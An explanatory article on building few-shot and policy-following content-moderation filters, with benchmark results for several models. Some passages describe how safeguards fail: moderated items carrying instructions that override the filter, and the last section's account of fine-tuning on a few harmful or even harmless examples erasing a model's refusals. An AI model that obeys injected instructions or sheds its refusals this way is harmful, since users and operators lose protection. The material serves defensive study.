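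Coverage-based selection tries to choose examples that together match every part of the new post. Suppose the post has a slur inside a quotation. Candidate A matches the slur at 0.9 and the quotation at 0.2, candidate B matches them at 0.85 and 0.25, and candidate C at 0.1 and 0.8. Ranking by total similarity puts A and B first with 1.10 each, ahead of C with 0.90. A coverage-based method instead adds up the best match for each part. A and B both mainly match the slur, so together they score only 0.9 + 0.25 = 1.15, while A and C score 0.9 + 0.8 = 1.70 and are chosen.

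Bonagiri and colleagues selected examples this way and compared three measures of similarity. The best on video titles was a version of BERTScore, which compares texts word by word:

score(Q, D) = Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(qᵢ, dⱼ)

The formula matches each word qᵢ in the new title Q to the closest word dⱼ in a candidate D and adds up these best matches. On the hate-speech dataset, the same measure was the best of the three for GPT-4o mini and the worst for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which did slightly worse with examples chosen this way than with none. All three measures were used to select relevant examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much worse randomly chosen ones would have performed.

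Zhang and colleagues tested random choice. They pooled toxic posts, spam and negative remarks into one "harmful" label and tried up to 192 demonstrations. Examples similar to the post being classified worked better than random ones when there were only a few, but random ones worked better when there were many. Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, reached an F1 of 91.8% with 192 random examples, compared with at most 86.3% with similar ones. Variety seems to matter more when the prompt has room for many examples. Random choice also needs fewer labels, because picking eight similar examples for each new post requires a much larger labelled pool. An "eight-shot" filter that picks examples this way may depend on hundreds or thousands of labels.

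The right number of demonstrations depends on the model. On video titles, GPT-4o mini scored 78.2% with eight demonstrations and 78.1% with fourteen, a difference too small to be meaningful. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that eight examples are enough to cover the few aspects of a short title. When Zhang and colleagues used random examples to detect toxic comments, two of their three models peaked at eight, while the third, Llama, was still improving at 128. A builder can start with eight and keep doubling until the score on the development set stops rising.

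Studies conflict on whether to balance harmful and harmless examples. Bonagiri and colleagues found that forcing equal numbers generally lowered accuracy, while Zhang and colleagues found that leaving the mix to chance made Llama unstable. One possible reason for the first result is that the labels of similar posts are useful evidence. If seven of the eight nearest posts are violations, the new one probably is too, and a forced four-four split removes that evidence. But nearest neighbours can mislead when one label dominates the pool. In the spam collection that Zhang and colleagues used, legitimate messages outnumbered spam by more than six to one, so the nearest neighbours of a spam message could easily be legitimate. Llama also struggled on toxic comments, where the pool was even, so a lopsided pool can't be the whole explanation for its instability. For a fixed set of demonstrations,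 rough balance is the safer choice, because the mix isn't evidence about any particular post.

The order of the examples can change the result too. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini did better when the most similar example came last, next to the new title. Mistral and Llama 2 did better when the examples stayed in the order in which the selection method had picked them. Eight demonstrations have 40,320 possible orders, too many to test, but a builder can test ten random ones on the development set. If the scores differ by more than a point or two, the filter depends too much on the order. Choosing the best-scoring order would only hide this problem, and the remedy is better examples or a different model.

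### New categories and unfamiliar posts

On a clean benchmark, a filter that learns only from its prompt can match a conventionally trained one. With 128 randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt, Llama reached an F1 of 97.1% on a set of English comments, half of them toxic. BERT, a much smaller language model, reached 96.9% after Zhang and colleagues trained it on 4,000 labelled comments from the same source.

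The researchers then tested whether a user could add a category. They removed the toxicity data from the pool, leaving spam and negative film reviews as the only harmful examples in the prompt, alongside legitimate messages and positive reviews. They asked the filter to block toxic comments. With enough of these other examples, it blocked over 98% of toxic comments even with no toxic examples in the prompt. One or two toxic examples helped a lot when the prompt held few others. This test is easier than adding a truly new category, because Llama's original training data certainly included toxic language. Someone who has to block a slur that appeared last month can't count on that. The success rate also covers only toxic comments, so it doesn't show how many harmless ones the filter blocked.

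Removing a category was harder. For users who don't mind toxic language, Zhang and colleagues relabelled a few toxic comments as benign. One or two were enough when the prompt contained little else, but as the number of other examples grew, the filter went back to blocking toxic comments. It then took four or more relabelled comments to stop it reliably. Stating in the prompt that toxic text was acceptable made the change more durable. With that statement and eight relabelled comments, the filter let through about 99% of toxic comments, even alongside 128 other examples.

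Zhang and colleagues took 3,000 English posts from Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, and people labelled 1,202 of them as toxic, spam or negative. With 48 demonstrations from public benchmarks, the filter's F1 was 88.7% on benchmark texts and 79.5% on the Mastodon posts. Replacing the demonstrations with Mastodon posts made performance slightly worse, but adding a one-sentence reason to each label helped.

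| Demonstrations | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From public benchmarks | 72.4% | 88.3% | 20.3% | 79.5% |
| From Mastodon | 71.4% | 83.6% | 22.4% | 77.0% |
| From Mastodon, with reasons | 96.6% | 80.0% | 1.9% | 87.5% |

Another language model wrote the reasons after receiving the correct labels. Each demonstration gave the reason before the label, so the filter probably also wrote its own reason before deciding. The experiment can't separate the benefit of reading reasons from that of writing one. F1 improved entirely because the filter raised fewer false alarms. It missed one harmful post in five, more than before. The change would therefore suit a service more concerned about over-blocking than about missed threats.

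The way the posts were chosen also distorts the figures. Half of the 3,000 came from the 16% of a larger sample that an earlier run of the same filter had flagged. If the results were reweighted to match the larger sample, the unimproved filter in the first row would have a recall of roughly 60% and a false positive rate of roughly 5%. On an ordinary day's posts, it would therefore raise fewer false alarms than the table suggests but miss far more.

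Adding reasons to the examples also helped with toxicity, the category closest to hate speech, but the scores stayed low. When the filter had to choose one label per post, its F1 for toxicity was 0.51 with benchmark demonstrations, 0.45 with Mastodon posts and 0.56 with Mastodon posts plus reasons. It often confused toxic posts with negative ones, and many posts were both. When Zhang and colleagues allowed several labels per post, the F1 for toxicity was 0.84. A filter whose categories overlap, as hate speech and harassment do, should be able to assign more than one label to a post.

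### Images and memes

Bonagiri and colleagues tried two ways of adding each video's thumbnail. First, they used an image-captioning model to describe the thumbnail and added the description to the prompt. This lowered accuracy for three of the four models, by up to four points. Captions tend to name the main objects and leave out the detail that makes a picture harmful. Captions from a second model worked slightly better, but GPT-4o mini still scored lower with them than with titles alone.

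Models that accept images were then given the thumbnail directly. GPT-4o mini rose from 70% without examples to 79% with eight and 80% with fourteen. With titles alone, the same model had gone from 69% to 79%, so nearly all of the improvement came from the examples, and the thumbnail added about one point. OpenFlamingo, an open model, stayed close to chance, at 50% without examples and 54% with fourteen. LLaVA, another open model, also scored 54% and could not take examples. Processing a thumbnail typically took 10 to 30 seconds. At 20 seconds each, a system that handles one post at a time gets through 4,320 a day.

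Video thumbnails are an easy case because the title usually describes the video. For pictures that are harmful on their own, such as explicit ones, a method that takes less computation uses an encoder like CLIP, which turns images and texts into vectors that can be compared with each other. The builder leaves the encoder unchanged, converts some labelled pictures into vectors, and trains a simple classifier that gives each number in the vector a weight. Training takes seconds, and the weights are few enough to learn from a modest number of examples.

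If this method scores a meme by adding a score for the picture to a score for the caption, it cannot represent a meaning that depends on the combination, however many examples it is given. For example, the caption about an unpleasant smell is harmless under a skunk but demeaning under a family from an ethnic minority, while "Meet our new [group] neighbours" is harmless under the family but demeaning under the skunk. Let s and f be the scores for the skunk and the family, and a and b the scores for the two captions. To flag both demeaning memes, f + a and s + b must each exceed the threshold. To pass both harmless ones, s + a and f + b must each stay below it. This is impossible because each pair of sums adds up to s + f + a + b, which would have to be both more and less than twice the threshold.

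A classifier can avoid this problem if it also receives the products of the picture's numbers and the caption's numbers, or if a single model processes the picture and words together. With either method, the development set should include all four combinations. A filter that classifies only three of them correctly has probably learned to flag one picture or one phrase regardless of what accompanies it.

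### Training on tens or hundreds of examples

Early work on quick filters often used prompt-tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short sequence of vectors that goes in front of every input, like an instruction written in numbers. Balashankar, Ma and colleagues (2023) write in *Improving Few-shot Generalization of Safety Classifiers via Data Augmented Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* that this method typically needed about 100 examples. They wanted to build a filter for a new rule from only five examples, whichever ones turned up, because a service can't choose which violations it sees first.

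When a new rule has only five labelled examples, one method adds similar examples from existing rules. It searches the labelled data for those rules, takes the 100 examples most similar to the five, and prompt-tunes PaLM, a language model with 62 billion parameters, on all 105. To test this, researchers split a set of Wikipedia comments into five rules, trained the model on four and treated the last as new. With hate speech against identity groups as the new rule, the model had an AUC of 0.73 before seeing any examples of it. AUC is the probability that a filter gives a random prohibited item a higher score than a random allowed one, so guessing gives 0.5. Putting the five examples in the prompt brought no improvement, with an AUC of 0.72. Training a LoRA adapter on the five gave 0.76, and prompt-tuning on them gave 0.75. Prompt-tuning on the five plus the 100 examples from existing rules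 gave 0.89.

The borrowed examples had to be similar to the originals. In a parallel test on moral judgements, adding 100 random examples from older rules barely helped. The way the search measured similarity also mattered, and one method, which looked for similar contexts, reached only 0.77 on hate speech. Borrowing examples also made the result less sensitive to the choice of the original five. But the older data was unusually relevant because the Wikipedia rules overlap heavily. A comment that attacks an identity group, for example, is often also an insult. Balashankar and colleagues report gains for less closely related rules too. A builder should still reread the borrowed labels, because a post that the old insult rule allowed may violate the new hate speech rule.

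A few hundred labelled examples are enough to train a filter on their own. Google's tutorial *Showcasing Agile Safety Classifiers with Gemma* (2024) trains a LoRA adapter for Gemma, a small open model with 2 billion parameters, on hateful comments from YouTube and Reddit. Depending on the number of passes through the data, the F1 was between 0.78 and 0.80 with 200 comments, between 0.77 and 0.81 with 400, and 0.83 or 0.84 with 800. Doubling the data from 200 to 400 comments made almost no difference, and doubling it again raised the F1 by about three points. Four passes through 800 comments took 22 minutes.

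Anyone copying Google's tutorial should use a separate development set to choose the training length. The tutorial reports results for several training lengths on the same test comments, so its best figures are slightly optimistic. A service should also label each comment by its own rule. The tutorial counts a comment as hateful if its hate score from human raters is at or above the median for the whole collection, which makes at least half of the comments hateful by definition, regardless of policy.

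Large models aren't always necessary. In *Like a Good Nearest Neighbor*, Bates and Gurevych (2024) trained filters on top of a small sentence encoder, which turns a text into a vector, starting with 100 labelled examples. Before classifying a new text, their method finds the most similar labelled text and appends its label and distance to the new one. One test was to detect insincere questions, many of them loaded questions meant to provoke. When very few of the first 100 examples were insincere, the method reached an average precision, which summarises precision across all levels of recall, of 30.7 out of 100, compared with 24.1 for the same encoder without the added information. When the 100 examples were balanced, the scores were 42.8 with the added information and 43.5 without it. In this test, the added information helped only when insincere questions were scarce, and balancing the examples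 improved the scores much more.

Their results also show how much a filter's score depends on which examples end up in a small training set. The 30.7 is an average over five random draws of training data, with a standard deviation of 8.9. A builder who trains once on 100 labels could get a filter well above or below that average without knowing it. Training on several draws and comparing the scores takes little compute with a model this small. Retraining an entire larger model brought no advantage here either. With 1,000 labels and scarce violations, Bates and Gurevych got 42.0 that way, while a simple classifier on an unchanged encoder scored 44.8.

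Later researchers tried to do most of the training before a new rule appears. In *STAND-Guard*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a model with 7 billion parameters on many moderation tasks at once, each with its own written guideline. They then tested it on tasks it had not trained on, giving it each task's guideline but no examples. Its average F1 on these tasks was 0.58, compared with 0.40 for the same model before this training and 0.59 for the much larger GPT-4 Turbo.

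Some results were far worse than the average, several of them on sexual content. The trained model's F1 was 0.80 on sexual content in the company's own data, which resembled its training data. On comments that another dataset labelled "sexually explicit", its F1 was only 0.13, compared with 0.48 for the untrained model. Training also lowered the F1 on a set of sexually offensive posts from 0.69 to 0.20. Categories with nearly the same name can be defined differently in two datasets, so a filter trained thoroughly on one definition may do worse on the other than a filter trained on neither. Results were much better for hate speech, where the trained model beat the untrained one on nearly every unfamiliar dataset, although on one of them its F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.46. A builder who starts from a ready-made moderation model should first test both it and an ordinary model on the service's own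 posts.

Other work fits the filter to the model it guards. In *LS-Guard*, Liang and Liao (2026) combine one adapter for general safety with another for each guarded model, trained on that model's failures. They used a full safety dataset for this, so their results don't show whether a handful of failures would be enough.

### Prompt or training

The number of labels often determines whether to prompt a model or train one. With one to about fifty, prompting usually makes more sense, because training on so few tends to give a weak or erratic filter unless the builder can borrow similar examples from older rules. With a few hundred, training is worth trying. Prompts with five random examples failed in the work of Balashankar and colleagues, however, because their model had already trained on closely related rules and the examples added little. GPT-4o mini gained 17 points on hate speech from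 eight examples, but software had picked them for each post from a labelled pool. A builder with only five random posts should expect a result closer to that failure than to the 17-point gain.

When there are many posts, running costs are a reason to train a filter rather than prompt a model. A prompt-based filter processes its demonstrations again with every post. If each demonstration takes 40 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), 8 demonstrations add 320 tokens to each post and 128 add 5,120. At a million posts a day, the larger set adds more than five billion tokens daily. Some systems can store the work done on a fixed set of demonstrations and reuse it, which cuts the cost sharply, but this is largely impossible if the filter picks new demonstrations for each post. A trained filter needs no demonstrations and can often use a much smaller model. For a forum with a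 few thousand posts a day, the savings may be too small to justify the effort of training.

A prompt is quicker to change than a trained filter. A moderator who finds a new kind of attack can add two examples to the prompt within hours. Training takes longer because collecting and labelling a few hundred posts takes days. Computing time is probably rarely the bottleneck, since training Gemma took 22 minutes. Both kinds of filter need another run on the development set after every change, but people are more likely to skip it after editing a prompt because the edit looks small.

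A prompt-based filter's decisions can change with the wording, choice and order of its examples, and when the company hosting the model replaces it with a new version. A trained filter stays the same until somebody retrains it, but two training runs on different samples of 100 posts can produce quite different filters.

Many services will want to start with a prompted model and have moderators check the posts it flags, along with a random sample of those it passes. The checked posts become the training set for a filter. Without the random sample, the only violations in that set would be ones the prompted model already catches, and the trained filter would miss the same kinds of violation. The trained filter should replace the prompted model only if it does better on a test set that neither has influenced.

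## Building a filter that reads a written policy

A conventionally trained filter learns a policy only from labelled posts, so changing the policy requires new labels and retraining. Developers can instead put the written policy in the model's prompt with every item. A moderator who wants to allow something new can then edit the policy, and the change applies from the next post.

A filter that reads a written policy works only if the model applies the text it receives. Many models can recognise nudity or a slur and still classify it the same way whether the policy allows or prohibits it.

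### The parts of the prompt

The table shows two versions of a prompt about nudity, one for a health forum and one for a service that allows no nudity.

| Part | Health forum | No-nudity service |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Judge the picture together with its caption. Use only this policy. | Same |
| Definition | "Nudity" means visible genitals, anus, or female nipple or areola. | Same |
| Violations | N1: nudity. N2: sexual activity, a sexual pose or a sexual caption. | Same |
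| Exceptions | E1: N1 does not apply if the post asks about or explains a health matter, including childbirth and infant feeding. | None, whatever the purpose of the picture. |
| Borderline examples | Rash on a bare breast, "Should I see a doctor?": allowed, E1. Topless holiday photograph, "Feeling healthy!": violates, N1. Self-examination photograph with a sexual joke as its caption: violates, N2. Bare breast, no caption: review. | Rash on a bare breast: violates, N1. Self-examination diagram that shows a nipple: violates, N1. Woman in a swimsuit: allowed. Man with a bare chest: allowed. |
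| Output format | One label ("violates", "allowed" or "review") and the deciding clause, if any. | Same |

OpenAI recommends four to six examples close to the boundary and a policy of 400 to 600 tokens. Its policy-reading model still gives reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but the shorter range did better in early tests. The specimen hate-speech rule is about 400 words long, so it probably fits, although adding all eight demonstrations for clause V3 would take it past 600 tokens. Hate speech and nudity policies can share a prompt, but OpenAI found that each extra policy slightly reduces accuracy. Separate prompts avoid that loss but double the number of calls.

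The output format determines what a moderator can do with the answer. A bare 0 or 1 is fastest. A clause number lets staff tell users which rule they broke, and a one- or two-sentence reason helps a reviewer check the decision. OpenAI says asking for a reason makes its model consider the policy more carefully. This fits the result on Mastodon posts, where adding reasons to the demonstrations sharply reduced false alarms.

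### Training a model to reason from a policy

OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 for prompts of this kind, in versions with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. It handles only text and writes out its reasoning before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the method comes from an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. OpenAI trained that tool by giving it policies and items to label, and rewarding it when its labels matched those of human experts.

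Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *GSPR*, describe a similar kind of training in more detail. They collected 19 sets of safety rules with 167 policies between them. For each training item, their software put a sample of the relevant rules in the prompt and always included the one that applied. The list therefore varied, and the model couldn't rely on a memorised set of categories. It first learned the answer format from 1,383 explanations written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model. Then came reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote several answers to each prompt and a formula scored them:

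R = R(format) × [α₁ R(safety) + α₂ R(category)]

The two weights, α₁ and α₂, add up to 1. If both are 0.5, an answer that correctly labels a post unsafe but categorizes it as harassment instead of hate speech scores 0.5, and an answer in the wrong format scores 0. Training then makes answers that score above their group's average more likely.

Rewarding the category matters because a filter can correctly label content unsafe but name the wrong category. On the four test sets that resembled the training data, GPT-5 was right about safety 85% of the time and about the category 75% of the time. Li and colleagues report that their model names the category over 45% more accurately than earlier filters trained by reinforcement learning. But those filters were trained only to separate safe from unsafe content, so a large gap was to be expected.

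The results for gpt-oss-safeguard come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). In the multi-policy test, each prompt contained several policies, and an answer counted as correct only if the model got every policy right. The other two columns give F1 on a moderation dataset that OpenAI published in 2022 and on ToxicChat, a public set of users' messages to a chatbot.

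| Model | Multi-policy accuracy | OpenAI moderation set | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b (base model) | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b (base model) | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| Safety Reasoner (internal) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |

The test is harsh, so a model can score as low as 46% even if it usually applies each policy correctly. If a prompt held ten policies and errors on them were independent, a model that was right 93% of the time on each would get all ten right only 48% of the time (0.93¹⁰). OpenAI doesn't state how many policies each prompt contained, so the scores are useful mainly for comparing models.

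The training helped most on the multi-policy test, adding 14 points for the larger model and 11.5 for the smaller, compared with 2.5 to 4 points on the public sets. One reason may be that the multi-policy test used OpenAI's own policies and labels, which probably resemble those in the training. The smaller model beat gpt-5-thinking on that test by 0.4 points, too little to mean much, and gpt-5-thinking was better on ToxicChat. Size made almost no difference on the public sets, so a builder with one simple policy has little reason to use the larger model.

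OpenAI names two limitations of gpt-oss-safeguard. Classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labeled examples can still outperform it, especially on complex risks. Its reasoning also takes time and computing power, which makes it hard to run on everything a platform hosts. In some launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning.

OpenAI's solution is to use small, fast classifiers to select the content that the reasoning model checks. This saves money, but violations can get past either filter. If the first passes on 95% of violations and the second catches 90% of those, together they catch 85.5%. The first filter can also undo the benefit of a written policy. When a moderator adds a new kind of attack to the policy, the small classifier may not recognise it, so the reasoning model never receives those posts. Checking a random sample of the posts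 that the first filter did not pass on will show whether this is happening.

Two weaknesses limit how far a service can trust the filter's answers. The written reasoning can contain claims that don't match the policy, so staff shouldn't paste it unchecked into a reply to an appeal. The item under review may also contain instructions to the filter, which it might follow. In a chat test of user messages written to override the operator's instructions, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b resisted 51% of the time, compared with 64% for its base model. OpenAI didn't repeat this test with the model working as a filter, so its rate in that role is unknown.

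### Moderation as a yes-or-no question

*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that skips the reasoning. It has 3 billion parameters and accepts text, images or both. Each prompt contains an instruction that sets how strict to be, one question (such as "Does this content promote violence?") and the item to judge. The model computes raw scores for "yes" and "no", which the filter converts into a probability of "yes", as in the three-label example earlier.

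If the logit for "yes" is 1 higher than the logit for "no", the probability of "yes" is 0.73, and if it is 3 higher, the probability is 0.95. The default threshold is 0.5. A continuous score lets a service send items that score between, say, 0.4 and 0.8 to a reviewer, which is harder with a model that returns only a label.

A long policy has to be split into questions. The sample hate-speech rule would need at least five, one for each violation, with the exceptions included. One might be "Does this post use a slur as an attack, rather than report it, quote it without endorsement or reclaim it?" Each question needs its own run, but the model produces only one token per run.

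Any label can be restated as the answer to a question, so the format allowed Calvi and colleagues to combine datasets with different categories into 54.1 million training samples. Many samples came in contrasting versions. For instance, a post attacking a religious group might appear once with a question about attacks on religion (yes) and once with a question about attacks on disabled people (no). A model that has only learned to detect abuse in general would get the second question wrong.

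Shieldstral was tested on 52 narrow categories that differed from those in its training data. Language models rewrote harmless texts so that some fitted a category and others fitted only a neighbouring one, and the filter had to answer the same question about both. Shieldstral's F1 was 91.3%. The 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard reached 94.1%, but it had to write out its reasoning each time. Language models wrote all the test items, so the scores may not carry over to real posts.

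A separate validation set shows how much the contrasting samples contributed. The correct answer was "yes" for about 62% of its items, so always answering "yes" would have given an F1 of about 77%. After training on public datasets alone, the model scored 61% because it missed more than half of the violations. Adding the generated samples raised F1 to 84%, but by a rough calculation the filter then wrongly answered "yes" to about half of the items that called for a "no", which F1 alone would not have revealed. Blending the weights of these two versions with those of a general-purpose model reduced that share to about one in eight and raised F1 to 89%.

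On standard text benchmarks, Shieldstral and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b had the same average F1, 84.9%. On three image benchmarks, Shieldstral averaged 83.8%, against 77.6% for the next-best filter. Memes are a likely weak point, because Calvi and colleagues labelled a picture and its text as unsafe only if at least one of them was unsafe on its own. A harmless caption under a harmless photograph therefore counted as safe, even if the two together demeaned somebody.

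### One photograph under two policies

Suppose a mother posts a photograph of herself breastfeeding, with a nipple partly visible, and asks whether the baby is latching on properly. The two prompts in the table above give different answers:

1. The nipple is visible, so the picture meets the definition of nudity and N1 applies under both policies.
2. Neither the picture nor the caption is sexual, so N2 applies under neither.
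3. The health forum has an exception for questions about infant feeding. The answer is "allowed, E1".
4. The no-nudity service has no exceptions. The answer is "violates, N1".

Without the caption, the health forum's filter can't determine why somebody posted the photograph and should answer "review". If the caption is a sexual remark instead, N2 applies despite E1. Rules on child sexual abuse material belong in a separate check that runs first, and no exception in either policy should weaken them.

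*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark built from cases like this one. It has 265 images and 28 policies on seven subjects, including one on nudity and one on violence and hate. Three vision models labeled facts about each image, such as whether a nipple is visible or whether the picture is health education, and the benchmark uses the majority answer. Short programs then applied each policy to those facts. The family policy blocks any visible nipple, while the medical policy blocks one only if the picture isn't medical or educational. A breastfeeding photograph from a health leaflet would therefore be blocked under the family policy but allowed under the medical one. A mother's own snapshot might be blocked under both, because the benchmark has no captions to explain its purpose.

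The benchmark also contains a kind of drafting error that causes trouble in real policies. Its general social-media policy allows medical content but blocks visible nipples except in art, cultural customs and sport. The text doesn't specify which rule takes precedence, but the program blocks the leaflet photograph. A filter that allowed the photograph would be marked wrong, even though its decision fits a fair reading of the policy. People who took the test matched the official labels 88% to 90% of the time.

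Half of the 2,000 prompts should be answered "block" and half "pass", and nearly every image appears with both answers. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, is based on pairs of prompts that show the same image under rules that require opposite answers. It is the average share of pairs in which the model gets both prompts right. For example, an image with two "block" prompts and two "pass" prompts gives four pairs. A filter that always blocks gets two of the four prompts right but none of the pairs. The table gives results for some of the models, including F1 on "new policies", which Song and colleagues kept out of their own filter's training.

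| Model | F1, average | Policy Shift Score, average | F1, new policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (general model) | 20.6 | 4.8 | 12.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B (filter) | 59.2 | 3.2 | 54.7 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL-7B (filter) | 51.0 | 4.0 | 39.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 57.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 74.2 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B (filter) | 76.9 | 72.1 | 67.0 |

GuardReasoner's F1 of 59 is lower than the 67 it would get by blocking everything. Its Policy Shift Score is 3, whereas choosing "block" or "pass" at random for each prompt would get about a quarter of the pairs right, for a score of about 25. This suggests that the filter nearly always gives the same answer about an image, whatever the policy says.

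Reasoning helps a general model follow the rule but slows it down. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, scored 18.6 on pairs when it answered directly and 29.8 when it reasoned first, while its time per image rose from 0.12 to 13 seconds.

### Pairs or rewards

PolicyShiftGuard-7B is the Qwen model in the first row after two rounds of training. The first teaches it to answer from a list of seven policies whose order and labels change from one example to the next. The second uses 1,908 boundary pairs, each with one image, a policy that blocks it and a policy that allows it. Ordinary training would grade the two prompts separately. Song and colleagues add a penalty that compares them:

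L = max(0, m − [s(block) − s(pass)])

Here s(block) is the model's score for "unsafe" when the policy blocks the image, s(pass) is its score when the policy allows it, and m is the gap the trainers want between the two scores. Suppose m = 1 and the breastfeeding photograph scores 2.0 under the no-nudity policy and 1.6 under the health forum's policy. The gap is 0.4, so the penalty is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score and receives the full penalty of 1.

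The comparison is essential to the method. After the first round, the 7B model's average F1 was 72.9. Further training on the boundary pairs lowered it to 59.2 without the penalty but raised it to 76.9 with the penalty. The second round raised the Policy Shift Score from 57.5 to 70.4 on new policies but lowered it from 83.1 to 73.8 on familiar ones, so a service that rarely changes its rules might do better to stop after the first round. Gemini had a higher F1 than PolicyShiftGuard on new policies, although it got fewer pairs right.

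Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, tried reinforcement learning instead. Their model receives an image and a policy, writes several answers, and is rewarded for those that reach the correct label. They trained one version, SafeGuard-VL-RL, on the same data as QwenGuard-7B, an earlier filter trained with ordinary supervised learning. They also built a test, SafeEditBench, from 62 pairs of images, each with an unsafe picture and a copy with the offending part edited out. The test applies five policies to these pairs, ranging from one that permits everything to one that forbids a kiss.

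| Model | Test set from the training source | UnsafeBench (one policy) | SafeEditBench (five policies) | General visual questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no safety training | 57.1 | 41.7 | 48.7 | 56.9 |
| QwenGuard-7B, supervised | 84.6 | 43.6 | 32.8 | 36.0 |
| SafeGuard-VL-RL, rewards | 71.8 | 62.4 | 45.6 | 57.0 |

Supervised training produced a model that did very well on familiar data but lost much of its ability elsewhere. Reinforcement learning avoided most of that loss, but it did not teach the model to follow changing policies, since the model scored slightly below the baseline with no safety training on SafeEditBench. Adding edited pairs to the training data raised the score to 49.4, less than one point above the baseline, which means little on a test this small.

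The evidence so far is stronger for boundary pairs. PolicyShiftGuard-7B scored 61.7 on SafeEditBench, which other researchers built, and it got 72% of pairs right on its own benchmark, compared with 4% for SafeGuard-VL-RL. The two filters started from the same model but trained on different data, so the pair penalty can't be credited with the whole difference. Song and colleagues also tested only the version of SafeGuard-VL trained with rewards alone. A fuller version, which first learned to describe unsafe images, reached 72.2 on UnsafeBench in the tests by Piao and colleagues, compared with 64.1 for PolicyShiftGuard. For a service with a single stable policy, the UnsafeBench score may matter more than the ability to follow new policies.

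### Rules, examples or both

*SafeVision* (Xu, Pan and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to an experiment that separates rules from examples. Its image filter learns a new category from a written definition and a few examples described in words, so nobody has to collect pictures, which is an advantage for explicit material. Xu, Pan and colleagues tested it on eight new categories, such as alcohol, gambling and bullying, but none was sexual content or hate speech. With four examples, the 8-billion-parameter version did about as well as GPT-4o and clearly better than two other specialised filters.

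Xu and colleagues then varied the number of examples from zero to ten. Their larger model generally improved with up to four examples and got worse with too many, perhaps because it relied on the examples instead of the definition. The 2-billion-parameter version kept reverting to the categories from its training. The number of examples made little difference to GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, another general model. Examples therefore seem to help only some models apply a written policy. The experiment can't show how well examples would work without a policy, because the prompts apparently included one throughout.

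The earlier test on toxic comments gives a little evidence that adding a written rule to examples helps, because relabelled examples changed the filter's behaviour more durably when the prompt also stated the new rule.

A rule alone works well when the people in charge can say where the line is, when the line moves often, or when nobody should be collecting examples. It is also the best way to convey an exception, because eight posts can't show that reporting an attack is fine whichever group was attacked. Examples alone suit a category that moderators can recognise but can't yet define, such as a new coded expression in its first week. They should be temporary, since each added post may shift the boundary in ways nobody intended.

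Most filters for hate speech and lawful sexual content should have a written rule followed by about four examples of cases that readers tend to get wrong. Before adding the examples, the builder should test the filter on them with only the rule. If the filter gets one wrong, either the example is useful or its label contradicts the rule, and a person has to decide which. Once a service has tens of thousands of reliable labels and a policy that rarely changes, a trained classifier is likely to be cheaper and more accurate.

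A builder can also run the missing experiment by testing four prompts on the same development set: the bare category name, the rule, the examples, and the rule with the examples. If the rule with the examples does no better than the rule alone, the examples only make each call more expensive. If the examples alone do as well as the rule with the examples, the rule may not be affecting the model's answers. The builder can check this by reversing one clause of the rule and seeing whether the answers change.

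## Keeping a language model safe after a few examples have steered it

Every filter misses something, so a service also relies on its language model to refuse prohibited requests. Before releasing a model, developers train it to refuse such requests, a step called safety alignment. A customer who then fine-tunes the model on a small dataset can weaken the refusals without noticing, because the model performs the new task as intended and the customer doesn't think to test whether it still refuses to write hateful content.

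In 2023, Qi and colleagues needed only about ten harmful training examples to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5, a commercial model, according to *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Research from 2025 and 2026 shows that harmless examples can do similar damage. It also offers defences, some of which restore refusals to about their original level.

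### Why refusals fade

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights to make the desired answers more likely. For a dataset D of requests x and answers y, it minimises a loss:

L(θ) = average over D of −log p(y | x, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights. If D contains only maths problems, the loss doesn't depend on how the model answers a request for hate speech. Training can therefore make the maths slightly better and the refusals much worse, because that change still lowers the loss. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

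Training moves a model's weights against the gradient of the loss, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Zhang, Ma and colleagues compared the gradients for refusals with those for maths and coding in open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The refusal gradients lay mostly along a few directions, while the task gradients spread over many, and the two often conflicted. Each training step on the new task can therefore move the model a little further from the weights that made it refuse.

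Longer fine-tuning weakens a model's safety further. Mistral-7B's attack success rate (ASR), the share of prohibited test requests it answers, rose from 24% before fine-tuning to 29% after five passes through GSM8K (about 7,500 school maths problems) and 42% after twenty. A small dataset offers little protection, because trainers usually go through it several times and each pass changes the weights again.

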